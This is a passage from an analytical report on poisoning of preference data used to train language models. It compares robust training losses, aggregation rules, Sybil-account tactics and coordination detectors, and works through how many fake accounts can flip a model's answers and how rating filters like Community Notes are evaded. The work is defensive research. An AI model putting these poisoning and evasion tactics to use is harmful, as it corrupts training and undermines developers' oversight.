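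They tested the method on 160,000 training pairs derived from Reddit, with 30% of the labels flipped, a rate they describe as a severe stress test. They then measured how far the trained model's probabilities were from those of a model trained on clean labels. When the attacker flipped the highest-impact pairs, the distance was 0.155 with DPO, 0.018 with Trim-K and 0.064 with the softer version. Trim-K fits this attack better than any other attack because the method removes exactly the pairs that the attacker chose.

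Against an attack aimed at a target model, combining trimming with a penalty for moving away from the reference model reduced the distance to 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone. These guarantees and most of the tests concern log-linear models, and the paper calls its experiments with small nonlinear models preliminary.

The score ignores which answer won, so a label is no more likely to be deleted because it dissents. Suppose the ten comparisons in the running example have different impact scores and the developer sets K to 1,000, a tenth of the labels. Trim-K deletes all the labels on the highest-impact comparison, 950 for A and 50 for B, and B still has 5% of the remaining labels. The other methods in this section that discard or discount labels treat the two sides less evenly.

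Even so, the deletions can affect the minority more. If the 50 agreed with everyone else on nine comparisons and dissented only on the one that Trim-K deleted, they would lose all their dissenting labels, while the majority would lose a tenth of its labels. This may be fairly common, because the score is high when two answers differ a lot, and people probably have more to disagree about in such pairs.

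### Treating minority labels as the problem

Adaptive-DPO does the opposite of Trim-K and looks for minority labels to reduce their influence. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed it for text-to-image models in *When Preferences Diverge*. They attribute minority labels to errors and to "valid but niche preferences" such as cultural differences or personal taste, and their method downweights both.

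One of the paper's examples is a pair of images for a prompt about a girl who used to be a cat. Of 25 people asked which image was better, 18 chose the left one, but the dataset's label favored the right one. The example is meant to illustrate a niche preference, yet 7 of the 25 (28%) agreed with the label.

The method gives each pair a score u, which is the product of two numbers. One is high when the model keeps predicting the opposite of the label, and the other is high when versions of the model from different stages of training disagree about the pair. The pair's weight is 1/(1 + k·u), where k is a positive constant. The method also requires a larger margin on pairs with a low score, which strengthens the majority further.

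Zhang and colleagues call the two numbers intra-annotator confidence and inter-annotator stability, but both come from versions of the model being trained and use no information about annotators. A label can therefore get a high score because the image pair is hard to learn, whatever the labeler thought of it.

The paper's evidence that minority labels do harm comes from random flips. Flipping 20% of the labels reduced an automatic quality score for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.16 to 0.00, a drop the paper equates with losing 52% of DPO's gain. The paper acknowledges that random flips differ from real minority labels, which may depend on how difficult the choice is or how good the images are. Flipping a label at random usually makes it wrong, so the experiment shows that errors are harmful. It doesn't show that learning from people with unusual taste makes a model worse, except by the standards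 of those who don't share that taste.

### When nobody is attacking

Most developers will have to choose their settings without knowing whether anyone is attacking. In their main test without an attack, Yang and colleagues set K to zero, which turns Trim-K into plain DPO, so the defense does no harm there. A developer worried enough to use Trim-K would set K above zero, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the result even on clean data. They also found that the bias from trimming and regularization could outweigh the effect of the attack when the attack budget was below 20% to 30% of labels. The published attacks that used 0.3% to 5% of the data are well below that range, so the defense might do more harm than the attack.

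The same choice arises with rDPO. If all 1,000 labelers are sincere and careful, the right value of c is zero, and any higher value reduces the influence of the 50. With Hölder-DPO, a developer who believes everyone is honest can reflect that belief only by reducing γ, which gives up some robustness to flips. Adaptive-DPO would weaken sincere minority labels by design, but it may miss some because it does not penalize a pair that every version of the model contradicts by the same amount.

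A training loss that does little harm to dissenters also does little to stop attackers who imitate them. A developer might accept the harm to dissenters in exchange for protection against attackers, but the added protection can be small. When 95% of labelers choose A, ordinary DPO with β = 0.1 already makes B extremely rare, so a redescending loss adds little protection against the 50 who choose B, even if they are attackers.

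Robust losses are therefore best suited to the case they were designed for, honest mistakes on questions where people share a standard. In other cases, Hölder-DPO's list of improbable labels could still be useful if the developer doesn't delete them automatically. The developer could reasonably ask about those labels again, since the people who gave them may have good explanations.

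## How much weight aggregation rules give a small group

Losses that discard contradicting labels work on one label at a time. A developer can instead set how much a whole group counts by choosing the aggregation rule, which combines everyone's preferences into a model. A rule that uses only the labels gives 50 attackers the same influence as 50 genuine dissenters if both groups would choose the same labels. Rules differ in how large that influence is and in whether fake accounts increase it.

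To compare the rules, suppose the 50 people who choose B in the running example open 200 accounts between them. With the 950 who choose A, the file then shows 1,150 labelers, and B's share rises from 5% to 17.4%. Most of the rules are recent, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of the work linking them to voting theory is still in preprint.

### Averaging everyone's labels

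Ordinary training is already an aggregation rule. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward model trained on pooled labels fits an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the labels. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a lottery. A model that answers at the rates it learned from the labels has the same average effect as one that picks a random labeler for each prompt and copies that person's choice. This holds if scores are weighted sums of known features and users ask the same mix of questions as the training data contains. The 50 would then get answer B 5% of the time, or 17.4% with 200 accounts.

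A chatbot trained using DPO with β = 0.1 favors the more popular answer much more strongly than this, because training raises the odds to the tenth power. If the two answers were equally likely before training, A is about six million times as likely as B afterward, even with 200 accounts favoring B. Neither dissenters nor attackers would notice any effect from the extra accounts.

Extra accounts matter far more when the vote is close. Suppose 500 sincere labelers prefer A, 450 sincere labelers prefer B, and 50 attackers also want B. With β = 0.1 and two answers that started level, the model's chance of answering B depends on the attackers as follows:

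- If they stay away, the odds of B are (450/500)¹⁰, and the model answers B 26% of the time.
- If they use one account each, the vote is tied at 500 to 500, and the model answers B 50% of the time.
- If they use 200 accounts, the odds are (650/500)¹⁰, and the model answers B 93% of the time.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that without the penalty for drifting from the reference model, the model always gives the answer the larger side prefers, even if that side's lead is tiny. A few votes can then completely reverse the model's behavior.

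Pooling also makes a reward model less accurate for minorities. When Chakraborty and colleagues trained one reward model on two simulated groups of equal size, it predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, worse than guessing.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a language model to satisfy whichever group it currently serves worst. The method first sorts labelers into a chosen number of groups by assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their labels, retraining each reward model on its group's labels, and repeating. It then trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group has the lowest.

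In the running example, suppose a group's satisfaction is the fraction of answers it likes. If the model answers B with probability q, the majority's satisfaction is 1 − q and the minority's is q. Maximizing the lower of the two gives q = 0.5, so 5% of the labelers get half the answers. Group size doesn't enter the calculation, so fake accounts add nothing, and five people in a cluster of their own would also get half.

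This helps dissenters a lot, and the majority need not lose much if the two preferences are compatible. In a small test, 80% of the simulated labelers wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones.

The larger test is less conclusive. GPT-4 was used both to simulate the annotators and to judge the answers. By the second group's preferences, the MaxMin models beat the starting model 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 45% to 46% for pooled training on groups split ten to one. But the MaxMin models seem to have been trained on evenly split groups, so the test doesn't show whether the clustering would find a minority of 5%. Pooled training on an even split reached 52% to 54%, so the like-for-like gain is two to eight percentage points.

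MaxMin-RLHF also depends on identifying which group is worst off. Preference pairs can't show this because they determine only the differences between scores within each group, so the developer has to choose a common zero point for all the groups.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid this problem by comparing the groups' DPO losses. Their method gives more weight to groups with higher losses and corrects for group size. If the model has one margin m for everyone, the majority's average loss is −log σ(m) and the minority's is −log σ(−m). The larger of the two is smallest at m = 0, where they are equal, so training again settles at 50%. At that point, one label for B has as much weight as nineteen labels for A.

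Ramesh and colleagues add each labeler's group to the prompt, so the model can also learn to answer the groups differently. They acknowledge that the worst-case objective may be too conservative and explore mixing it with the ordinary average. In the running example, a mix of 90% average loss and 10% worst-group loss gives a predicted preference for B of 14.5%. With 200 accounts, the prediction rises to about 26%, because the average part again gives extra accounts more weight.

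### Why an invented group gets the same protection

A worst-off-group rule has to identify the groups and measure how badly the model serves each one. If it does both from the labels, attackers can supply the evidence for both. Fifty accounts that consistently choose B look like a group, and since the majority prefers A, they also look neglected. The more unusual their choices, the worse the model appears to serve them and the more weight they get.

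A group can do damage even without a goal. Suppose the developer groups labelers by the firm that supplied them, and one firm's 50 workers click at random. Because no model can predict random clicks, these workers' average loss is never below log 2, about 0.69, and it reaches that minimum only when the margin is zero. A shared model that minimizes the highest group loss therefore keeps the margin at zero on every comparison these workers judge, and the votes of the 950 people who agree on A have no effect.

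Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, prove related results for classifiers, which sort cases into categories. Their attacker can replace a randomly chosen fraction c of the training examples with anything. If a group makes up a fraction r of the honest data, the attacker can change the rate at which a given classifier appears to approve its members by up to

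c / ((1 − c) · r + c)

Small groups are the easiest to misrepresent. Corrupting 1% of the data can misrepresent a group that makes up half the population by about 2 percentage points, but a group that makes up 5% by about 17 points.

Blum and colleagues show that when a rule is based on the worst group's error, an attacker can sometimes cause a loss of accuracy that doesn't shrink toward zero as c does. Some other fairness requirements are much safer. For example, if a classifier must approve every group at the same rate and may randomize its decisions, the loss is at most proportional to c. So only some ways of protecting small groups create this vulnerability, though the requirements Blum and colleagues study have no direct equivalent for chatbot answers.

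Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of satisfaction creates a similar opening. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a model which maximizes total satisfaction subject to such a floor behaves as if it gave extra weight to exactly the people who would otherwise fall below it. They tested this on the estimated preferences of 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset. Without a floor, some annotators were worse off than if the model had chosen between answers at random. The floor removed that harm, but average satisfaction fell, mostly because of a few people who were hard to satisfy. Those people may well be sincere, but fake accounts designed to be hard to satisfy would get the same extra weight.

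A developer could protect only groups above a certain size, but attackers can reach any threshold with enough accounts. It could also define groups by facts it knows independently of the labels, such as the country where it recruited people. This would make it harder for attackers to invent a group, though they could still join one, and minorities united only by taste or belief would get no protection.

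### How a sincere dissenter comes to exaggerate

Some aggregation rules give honest people a reason to misreport. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows this with small examples in which a method estimates each labeler's scores and then combines them. Suppose Ann cares only about detail and Ben only about warmth. A balanced answer has ½ unit of each, and a dry answer has ¾ of a unit of detail and no warmth.

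If Ann and Ben are both honest and the method adds up their scores, the balanced answer scores ½ + ½ = 1 and the dry one scores ¾ + 0 = ¾. The balanced answer wins, and Ann's satisfaction is ½. Suppose Ann instead pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, by picking the colder answer whenever two are equally detailed. The balanced answer then appears to be worth ½ − ½ = 0 to her, so its total drops to ½ and the dry answer wins. Ann's real satisfaction rises to ¾, and Ben's falls from ½ to 0.

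Ann can do the same to MaxMin-RLHF. Suppose Ben now gives detail and warmth a weight of ½ each. The balanced answer gives Ann and Ben ½ each, while the dry answer gives Ann ¾ and Ben ⅜, so the rule picks the balanced one because its lowest score is higher. If Ann pretends to dislike warmth, the balanced answer appears to give her 0, and the rule picks the dry one because its lowest score is still Ben's ⅜.

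Ann is still a sincere dissenter, because she prefers the dry answer and exaggerates only how much she dislikes the other one. If she thinks everyone else is exaggerating too, honest labeling may seem naive to her.

In another example from the same paper, a single strategic labeler does far more damage than in Ann's case. Of 1,000 labelers, 999 prefer A, each with 1/999 of the maximum strength the method allows. The last labeler very slightly prefers B and falsely reports the maximum liking for a feature that only B has and nobody cares about. This claim slightly outweighs the other 999 preferences combined, so the model switches to B, and total satisfaction falls from nearly its maximum to nearly zero.

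This is a worst case, because it requires everyone else to care very little. By the same arithmetic, 50 attackers who claim full strength outweigh 950 honest people only if the honest people's average strength is below about 5% of the maximum. With 200 attacker accounts against the same 950 people, the threshold rises to about 21%.

Pooled training is less open to this kind of exaggeration, because each choice counts once and labelers can't claim a stronger preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, pooled training leaves no incentive to lie if labelers always choose the answer they prefer and the model gives answers at the rates it learned. Kim and colleagues show that if training instead pushes the model toward the top-scoring answer, the result is the Borda count, a voting rule that rewards an answer for each alternative ranked below it. Labelers can then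 help their favorite by marking down its closest rival, an incentive that An and Du list among the field's open problems.

### What it costs to remove the incentive

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proves that, however much data is collected, every such rule with k labelers can fall short of the best model by at least (k − 1)/k, on a scale where the best model's average satisfaction is close to 1. This shortfall is at least half with two labelers and at least 99.9% with 1,000.

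The proof treats answers as candidates in an election. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to lotteries imply that a strategyproof rule must let one fixed voter decide, choose between two fixed candidates, or pick at random among rules of these kinds. Suppose each of 1,000 labelers has a different favorite answer, but all like the same second choice almost as much. Using a randomly chosen labeler's favorite satisfies one person, while the shared second choice would satisfy nearly all 1,000. But a rule that promoted the second choice would give labelers a reason to understate how much they like it.

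Even a strategyproof rule would not necessarily stop coordinated poisoning. Strategyproofness means that no labeler can gain by misreporting alone, but 50 labelers who coordinate may still gain together. Attackers who want the model to answer B also don't need to misreport, because the rule treats that goal as their preference. They can report B and get the same influence as a genuine dissenter.

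### The median

The paper's own proposal, the pessimistic median, accepts a small incentive to misreport. It works in three steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights on the features of an answer, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median across labelers for each feature separately, considering every value within those margins.
3. Choose the model that does best under the least favorable of the resulting medians.

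If 950 labelers put a positive weight on a feature and 50 put a negative one, the median is positive no matter how extreme the 50 are. Posing as 200 doesn't change this, and they would need more than 950 accounts to reverse it. Putting a huge weight on an irrelevant feature fails too, because the median of 999 zeros and one huge number is zero. But 50 genuine dissenters can't make the median negative either. On a feature that splits everyone else 500 to 450, attackers or dissenters can tip the result if they have more than 50 accounts. Attackers can easily get that many by making up identities.

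The guarantee assumes that scores are weighted sums of known features, that the model can adjust each feature without affecting the others, and that each labeler's comparisons cover the range of things a model might do. It also assumes that the developer assigns the comparisons, so it doesn't cover attackers who write their own prompts. Under these conditions, a labeler's gain from lying is at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeler, so quadrupling n halves the limit.

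The paper also bounds how far the model can fall short of the best one. Part of that bound grows as k√(d/n), where k is the number of labelers, d is the number of features, and n is the number of comparisons per person. With 1,000 labelers and 15 features, the number of features Wojtowicz and colleagues used for Community Alignment, each person would have to make about 15 million comparisons to bring this part below 1, ignoring constants. Nobody could make that many, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for a realistic dataset, though the method may do much better than its bound.

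The claim that the median approaches the best model as labelers are added also appears to hold only if preferences are distributed symmetrically. Suppose 950 people prefer A with strength 0.01 and 50 prefer B with strength 1. The average preference favors B, but the median favors A, however many people are added in the same proportions. Discounting the 50 is right if they are only pretending to care that much, but if they are sincere, it overlooks a group with a lot at stake.

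### Proportional shares

Kim and colleagues propose that a group's influence should match its size. They require the model to give each group's favorite answer a probability of at least some fixed proportion of the group's share of the population. They also limit how high a group can raise its favorite's probability by misreporting its preferences, and the limit depends on the group's true share. In the strictest version, the limit equals the share, so a group of 5% can't raise its favorite's probability above 5% by misreporting.

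Picking a random person and giving their favorite answer meets both requirements perfectly, but preference pairs don't contain enough information to do it. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair of answers then splits 50/50. The same is true if half ranks them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, but now B is the favorite of half the people instead of nobody. Kim and colleagues therefore calculate which population shares are consistent with the data and build a model that fits that range.

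The cap limits what a group gains by lying about its preferences, but the group can still raise its cap by exaggerating its size. If 50 people use 200 accounts, their apparent share and their cap are both 17.4%. The reliability of a proportional rule therefore depends on how accurately it counts real people.

Proportionality also makes attackers' influence visible in the model's answers, because the model gives the 50 labelers' answer one time in twenty. This is a serious problem if that answer is insecure code.

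Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that letting a random labeler decide can also lose almost all the achievable satisfaction if a few people care intensely about something that the majority mildly opposes. The loss was limited in their four datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, because preferences did not follow that pattern.

The table shows how often one shared model would answer B under each rule, if it started equally likely to give either answer. The figures are the same whether the small group consists of dissenters or attackers.

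| Rule | 50 accounts choose B | 200 accounts choose B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled labels, β = 0.1 | almost never | almost never |
| Pooled labels, β = 1 | 5% | 17% |
| Worst-off group | 50% | 50% |
| 90% average, 10% worst-off group, β = 1 | 14.5% | 26% |
| Median | never | never |
| Proportional shares | 5% | 17% |

### Separate models for separate people

If the 50 had their own model, it could always answer B while everyone else's answered A. Dissenters would get all they wanted without affecting the majority. Attackers would affect only a model that nobody else used, and they would gain nothing by posing as 200 people. On this view, personalization makes it unnecessary to find out who is sincere, because it confines each group's influence to its own members.

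This works well for tone, length and format. It works less well for harmful behavior, because a model can also affect people who don't use it. A personal model that helps its owner stalk someone harms the person being stalked, and insecure code written for one developer can end up in software that millions of people run. A company will therefore want some refusals and safety checks to apply to everyone. If it trains these on user preferences, it has to combine those preferences, which brings back the original problem for the behavior that matters most.

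Personalizing a model for each group may not fully separate the groups' influence either. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, a paper from Apple, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) train one shared model for groups taken from user records or found by clustering. Their method subtracts a group's average past reward from the reward for each new answer, then divides by the spread of that group's rewards. An answer that earns 0.4 then counts as good for a group that usually gets 0.3, even if another group usually gets 0.8. This raised accuracy at predicting which of four films a user would watch next from 63.8% to 65.8%. But every group's feedback still changes the same parameters, so the design does not guarantee that one group's feedback affects only that group's answers. The division could even help attackers, because tiny differences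 in reward produce large training signals for a group whose rewards hardly vary.

Clustering people by their labels also lets attackers choose which cluster to join. Suppose 50 attackers copy 50 sincere dissenters on most comparisons and depart from them only where it serves the attack. In a pooled dataset with 950 other labelers, the attackers are 4.8% of the labelers. In a separate model for the dissenters' cluster, they are half, and with 200 accounts they would be 80%. Personalization would then protect the majority by concentrating the attackers in the minority's cluster, where they would control the model. New users whose first few choices resemble the dissenters' would get that model too.

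Training a separate model for each person would avoid this, since attackers could corrupt only their own models or those of accounts they had taken over. But few people make enough comparisons to train a model alone, so each model has to be trained partly on the choices of similar people, and attackers can pose as similar people.

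## Evidence about who the labelers are and whether they acted together

A rule that gives each group its proportional share needs an accurate count of people, and labels can't provide one. To find out whether the 50 accounts that choose B belong to 50 people, a developer has to look at how they signed up, where their pay goes, which devices they use and when they work.

Evidence about the labelers may show that one person runs several accounts, or that different people share a plan. Often it shows only that they have a common background, such as an employer, a language or a friend who told them all about the work. None of it directly shows whether a label is honest, and most of it has an innocent explanation.

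| Evidence | The most it usually supports | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Several accounts share payment details or a device | common control | relatives share a bank account or a computer |
| Accounts sign up within a few days of each other | common background, perhaps a plan | a hiring round or a news event |
| One person recruited them all | common background | friends tell friends about paid work |
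| A message tells recruits to choose B whatever they think | common plan to misreport | some recruits ignored it |
| Accounts submit labels at the same moments | common control or a plan | a shift starts at nine |
| Accounts pick the same obscure items | common plan | a shared interest |

### Showing that accounts belong to different people

In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as many. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a large computer network can't realistically prevent this unless a trusted authority vouches that each identity belongs to someone different. Without an authority, the network can only set tests that one participant couldn't pass for several identities at once. A participant with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can still pass as ten. If the tests happen at different times, a participant can reuse the same resources for each test and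 pass as any number of identities.

A labeler with ten free hours can do an hour's work from each of ten accounts, so the finished work doesn't show that ten people did it. Asking the holders of all ten accounts to join a video call at the same time would be a better test.

References from existing labelers don't solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs three references, three attackers among them can admit as many false accounts as they like, which is a special case of another of Douceur's results. Some defenses use the whole network of who knows whom. In *SybilControl*, Li, Mittal and colleagues warn that attackers can trick their way into such networks, and that these defenses may overestimate how well connected honest users are. A tight-knit minority with few outside connections could look like a cluster of false accounts.

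A developer can appoint an authority to certify labelers' identities, which the networks Douceur had in mind could not do. Older research often recommends this too. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reviewed 90 papers, about half of which either proposed certification or described the problem without solving it. Certification then depends on how reliable the authority's checks are.

Douceur also warned about systems that rely on an authority without realizing it, for example by treating internet addresses as identities. The voter identifiers in the public Chatbot Arena log come from network addresses, so one person who votes from home, work and a phone may look like three people, and everyone at a university may look like one person.

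Phone numbers are harder to get in bulk, but they are still cheap. X requires a verified number from people who rate Community Notes, the short corrections that users attach to misleading posts. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Gaming Consensus* that maintaining an eligible account costs about $3 a month, so 200 accounts would cost $600 a month. On a paid labeling platform, false accounts might even make a profit, since each earns wages.

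A good work history is weak evidence too. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) used Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to classify Reddit posts, and accepted only workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rate. Several prolific workers still labeled posts without reading them. According to the paper, many employers avoid rejecting bad work for fear of poor reviews, so dishonest workers keep their high ratings.

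### Looking for traces of a plan

When different people do control the accounts, an investigator can look for behavior that independent people would be unlikely to share. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, describe a general method:

1. Choose a trace that would be suspicious if many accounts shared it, such as posting the same images or being active in the same short periods.
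2. Link each account to its traces, ideally giving rare traces more weight than common ones.
3. Connect accounts whose traces are unusually similar, and discard the weaker connections.
4. Examine the groups of accounts that remain connected.

For preference data, the traces could be which prompts a labeler judged and when. Suppose 1,000 labelers each judge 100 prompts drawn at random from 100,000. Two labelers would share 0.1 prompts on average, but there are nearly 500,000 pairs of labelers, so about 80 pairs would share at least three prompts by chance. An investigator who looked only at those pairs would accuse innocent people. Chance couldn't explain, however, a group of 50 accounts in which each shared 20 prompts with every one of the other 49. In the running example, overlap wouldn't be evidence of coordination, because everyone judged the same ten comparisons.

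Pacheco and colleagues tried the method on five Twitter datasets. In tweets about the 2019 Hong Kong protests, they kept only the strongest 1% of connections between accounts that posted similar images. This left three clusters with 315 accounts, some supporting the protests and some opposing them. In tweets from around the 2018 US midterm elections, they looked for accounts that used the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. The largest group on one day had 404 accounts, all posting through a gun-control campaign app. Another match was a pair of accounts sharing an animal-welfare group's election endorsements.

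These results show that the method can find political campaigning, but Pacheco and colleagues say that it doesn't reveal intent or authenticity, and they recommend checking the clusters by hand. Software that looks for automated accounts wouldn't settle whether the campaigning is deceptive either, because in two of the three datasets where they could check, most of the coordinated accounts behaved like humans.

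Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, tried to distinguish hostile coordination from ordinary coordination. They trained a classifier on ten campaigns that Twitter had linked to governments and on four legitimate groups: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, security researchers and randomly chosen users. The classifier used the size and shape of networks built from retweets, shared links and similar behavior.

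When tested with weekly data on new activity from groups in its training data, the classifier detected 98.2% of the hostile activity, and 98.5% of its alarms were correct. On groups outside its training data, it detected 87.7%, but only 60% of its alarms were correct. That share fell to 28% when hostile groups were rarer in the test.

Those figures imply that the classifier flagged between 20% and 30% of the legitimate activity. At a rate of 25%, if only one group in a hundred were hostile, about 97% of the groups it flagged would be legitimate. Most developers' situation is probably closer to the harder test, because they have no record of past attacks by the same people.

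Vargas and colleagues looked at the ten days on which the classifier most often mistook legitimate activity for a campaign. On three of them, politicians were reacting to the same event, such as the State of the Union address or Remembrance Sunday. Labelers can also react to the same event, perhaps when a new batch of work appears or an update changes the chatbot's style.

### Which items people choose

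Where labelers choose what to judge, their choices may reveal their aims. The closest research is on academic peer review, where reviewers often bid for the papers they want to review. Some trade favors by bidding for each other's work. *CABAL* (2026) groups methods for detecting such collusion by what they look for: a reviewer with unusual bids, reviewers who bid heavily on one another's papers, or reviewers whose bids converge on the same papers. Mutual bidding has no direct equivalent in labeling, but the other two kinds of method could apply on a site where volunteers choose prompts.

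Collusion detectors have had discouraging results in peer review. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) simulated colluders who made up 5% of reviewers, and set every detector to wrongly accuse 5% of the innocent reviewers. The highest F1 score any detector achieved against any collusion strategy was 0.322, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of colluders caught with the share of accusations that are correct.

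In a pool of 1,000 reviewers with 50 colluders, that best score means catching about 19 colluders and accusing about 48 innocent people. The test for unusual bidding frequency caught none of the colluding pairs, because partners who work on similar topics have ordinary reasons to bid on each other's papers. Attackers who target a subject that many sincere labelers care about would be hard to notice for the same reason.

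With 1,000 labelers, there are about 10⁸⁵ possible groups of 50, too many to examine. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) narrows a similar search by starting from clusters of reviewers with similar interests and institutions. It examines how each cluster scores papers, then tries to remove reviewers who aren't colluding from the suspicious clusters. This is efficient if colluders know each other through work. But for preference labels, it would direct the search toward communities, whose members often sincerely share tastes.

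### Real people who looked like fake networks

Social media companies have repeatedly mistaken unusual users for participants in organized deception. The technology site Motherboard confirmed that one of the 2,753 accounts Twitter believed were linked to a Russian troll farm belonged to a real American, Robert Delaware. Global Voices' *In the Fight Against Pro-Kremlin Bots, Tech Companies Are Suspending Regular Users* (2018) reports that Twitter restricted nearly all of the 106 accounts whose usernames matched those on a list of suspicious Reddit accounts. Some appeared to be fake or spreading spam, but others seemed to belong to real people with no obvious connection to Russia, including a marketer in Brazil, so a shared username was weak evidence of common control.

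Heavy activity can also mislead investigators. Truthdig's *Speed-Tweeting Human ‘Bots’ Swept Up in Election Crackdown* reports that Twitter's screening repeatedly suspended or froze the accounts of people who simply tweeted about politics very often. An enthusiastic volunteer who rates hundreds of answers a day could be wrongly flagged in the same way.

The clearest case of innocent people resembling an attack comes from Ethiopia. In November 2020, the government sent troops into the Tigray region and cut off its telecommunications. Many new Twitter accounts appeared, and within about a week they were posting nearly a quarter of the tweets about the crisis. Almendron's *Ethiopia's cracking down in Tigray, but activists are spreading the news* reports that most of these accounts were run by real people, although the activity looked like the work of bots. The evidence came from an analysis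 of nearly 90,000 tweets and interviews with members of the diaspora.

DFRLab's *Ethiopian diaspora groups organize click-to-tweet Tigray campaigns amid information scarcity* (2021) describes coordinated campaigns, run mainly by members of the diaspora, in which supporters clicked a link to post a tweet. Government supporters ran their own campaign, with instructions for opening an account and a stock of prewritten tweets. Good Authority's *In Ethiopia's digital battle over the Tigray region, facts are casualties* found that new accounts posted 30% of that campaign's tweets on its two busiest days. Sudden sign-ups, new accounts and matching text would all be warning signs in a log of chatbot ratings, yet in the diaspora's case they came mostly from real people with a cause.

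The interviews mattered because the tweets alone had suggested the wrong answer. A developer could similarly contact a sample of the accounts, though people who knew each other would still have to explain whether they had planned their labels together.

Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy defined "coordinated inauthentic behavior" as working together to mislead others about who the participants are or what they are doing (EU DisinfoLab, 2021), so coordination alone doesn't meet the definition. The distinction between an open campaign and coordinated poisoning is similar. But a cluster in a network shows only that its members cooperated, not that they deceived anyone. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) noted that no one had yet reported separating authentic from inauthentic coordination automatically.

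A developer therefore needs evidence of the deceit itself. The strongest evidence would be a recruitment message telling people to choose B regardless of which answer they prefer, or payment records showing that one person controls several accounts presented as independent.

### Judging raters by whether they agree

After problems with careless workers, *Brexit Means Brexit* removed those who often disagreed with the rest, without investigating who they were or whether they had acted together. Eight people labeled each post, and the researchers classed a worker as malicious if their labels matched the majority of the other seven less than 25% of the time. This rule may be sensible for questions with a right answer, but in the running example it would remove all 50 people who choose B.

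A rule like this can also fail when there are enough attackers. Community Notes filters out raters unless at least two thirds of their ratings match the system's final decisions. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested the published algorithm on simulated ratings by 10,750 people. The filter worked well when bad raters made up less than about 10% of the total. At about 12%, raters who consistently marked down helpful notes had changed the final decisions enough to look reliable, and the system stopped publishing truly helpful notes. Raters who targeted only one side's notes needed to make up between 5% and about 20% of the total, depending on how polarized the honest raters were and which notes they chose to rate.

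Disagreement among raters doesn't prove that they are independent. Community Notes normally publishes a note only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on the system, showed in simulations that one attacker could give accounts different rating histories and then use them all to support the same note. Fewer than ten such ratings would have been enough to publish up to 10.7% of the recent notes with below-median scores. A developer who looked only at the labels might mistake these accounts for independent raters.

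Reusing the same accounts makes them easier to detect, because they keep appearing together on the targeted notes. X looks for such patterns and can drop the ratings or recalculate a note's score without them. Selvam and colleagues consider this the existing safeguard best suited to the attack. An attacker can avoid it by using more accounts, which costs more.

### Drawing the labelers at random

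A developer can prevent much of the problem by choosing labelers at random from its users instead of accepting volunteers. When anyone can volunteer, attackers control how many of their own accounts take part. Suppose a chatbot has a million honest users, 950 of whom volunteer to rate answers. If 50 attackers also volunteer, they make up 5% of the labelers. If the developer instead draws 1,000 accounts at random from all users, the same 50 attackers have about a 5% chance of getting even one account into the sample.

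The attackers would need about 52,600 accounts to make up 5% of the sample on average. At $3 each, the accounts would cost about $158,000 a month instead of $150.

X uses a version of this idea. It lets people rate any note but also asks some contributors for ratings. It then recalculates each note's score from the requested ratings alone, and doesn't show the note as helpful if the two scores differ too much. Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note could cost about $30 without such sampling. If the system sampled 1% of users, an attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts, which would raise the cost to about $3,000.

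A developer could likewise train one reward model on volunteers' labels and another on labels from randomly chosen people. If the two models disagreed about B, the developer would know that the volunteers were unusual, but not whether they were attackers or just cared more. It could keep collecting volunteers' feedback and use the random sample to estimate how common their view is.

Random selection works less well if most people ignore the invitation. Suppose attackers hold 0.1% of accounts and always accept, while only 2% of other users do. The attackers would then make up nearly 5% of the labelers. Paying people to take part and following up with those who don't answer would reduce this effect. The developer should also keep the chosen labelers' identities private, so that outsiders can't easily find and bribe them.

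It also matters which pool the annotators are drawn from. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, hired theirs through a labeling company. Drawing at random from such a company's workforce protects against volunteers who arrive in a group, but not against attackers who already work there. If the company had 5,000 honest workers, about 260 attackers would make up 5% of an average sample.

A random sample can also contain too few members of a small minority to learn what they want. A sample of 1,000 labelers would include about ten people from a group that makes up 1% of users. The developer can recruit more people from groups it knows about and give each of their labels less weight when estimating the views of all users, but it can't do this for a minority it hasn't discovered.

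### Comparing the labelers with a survey

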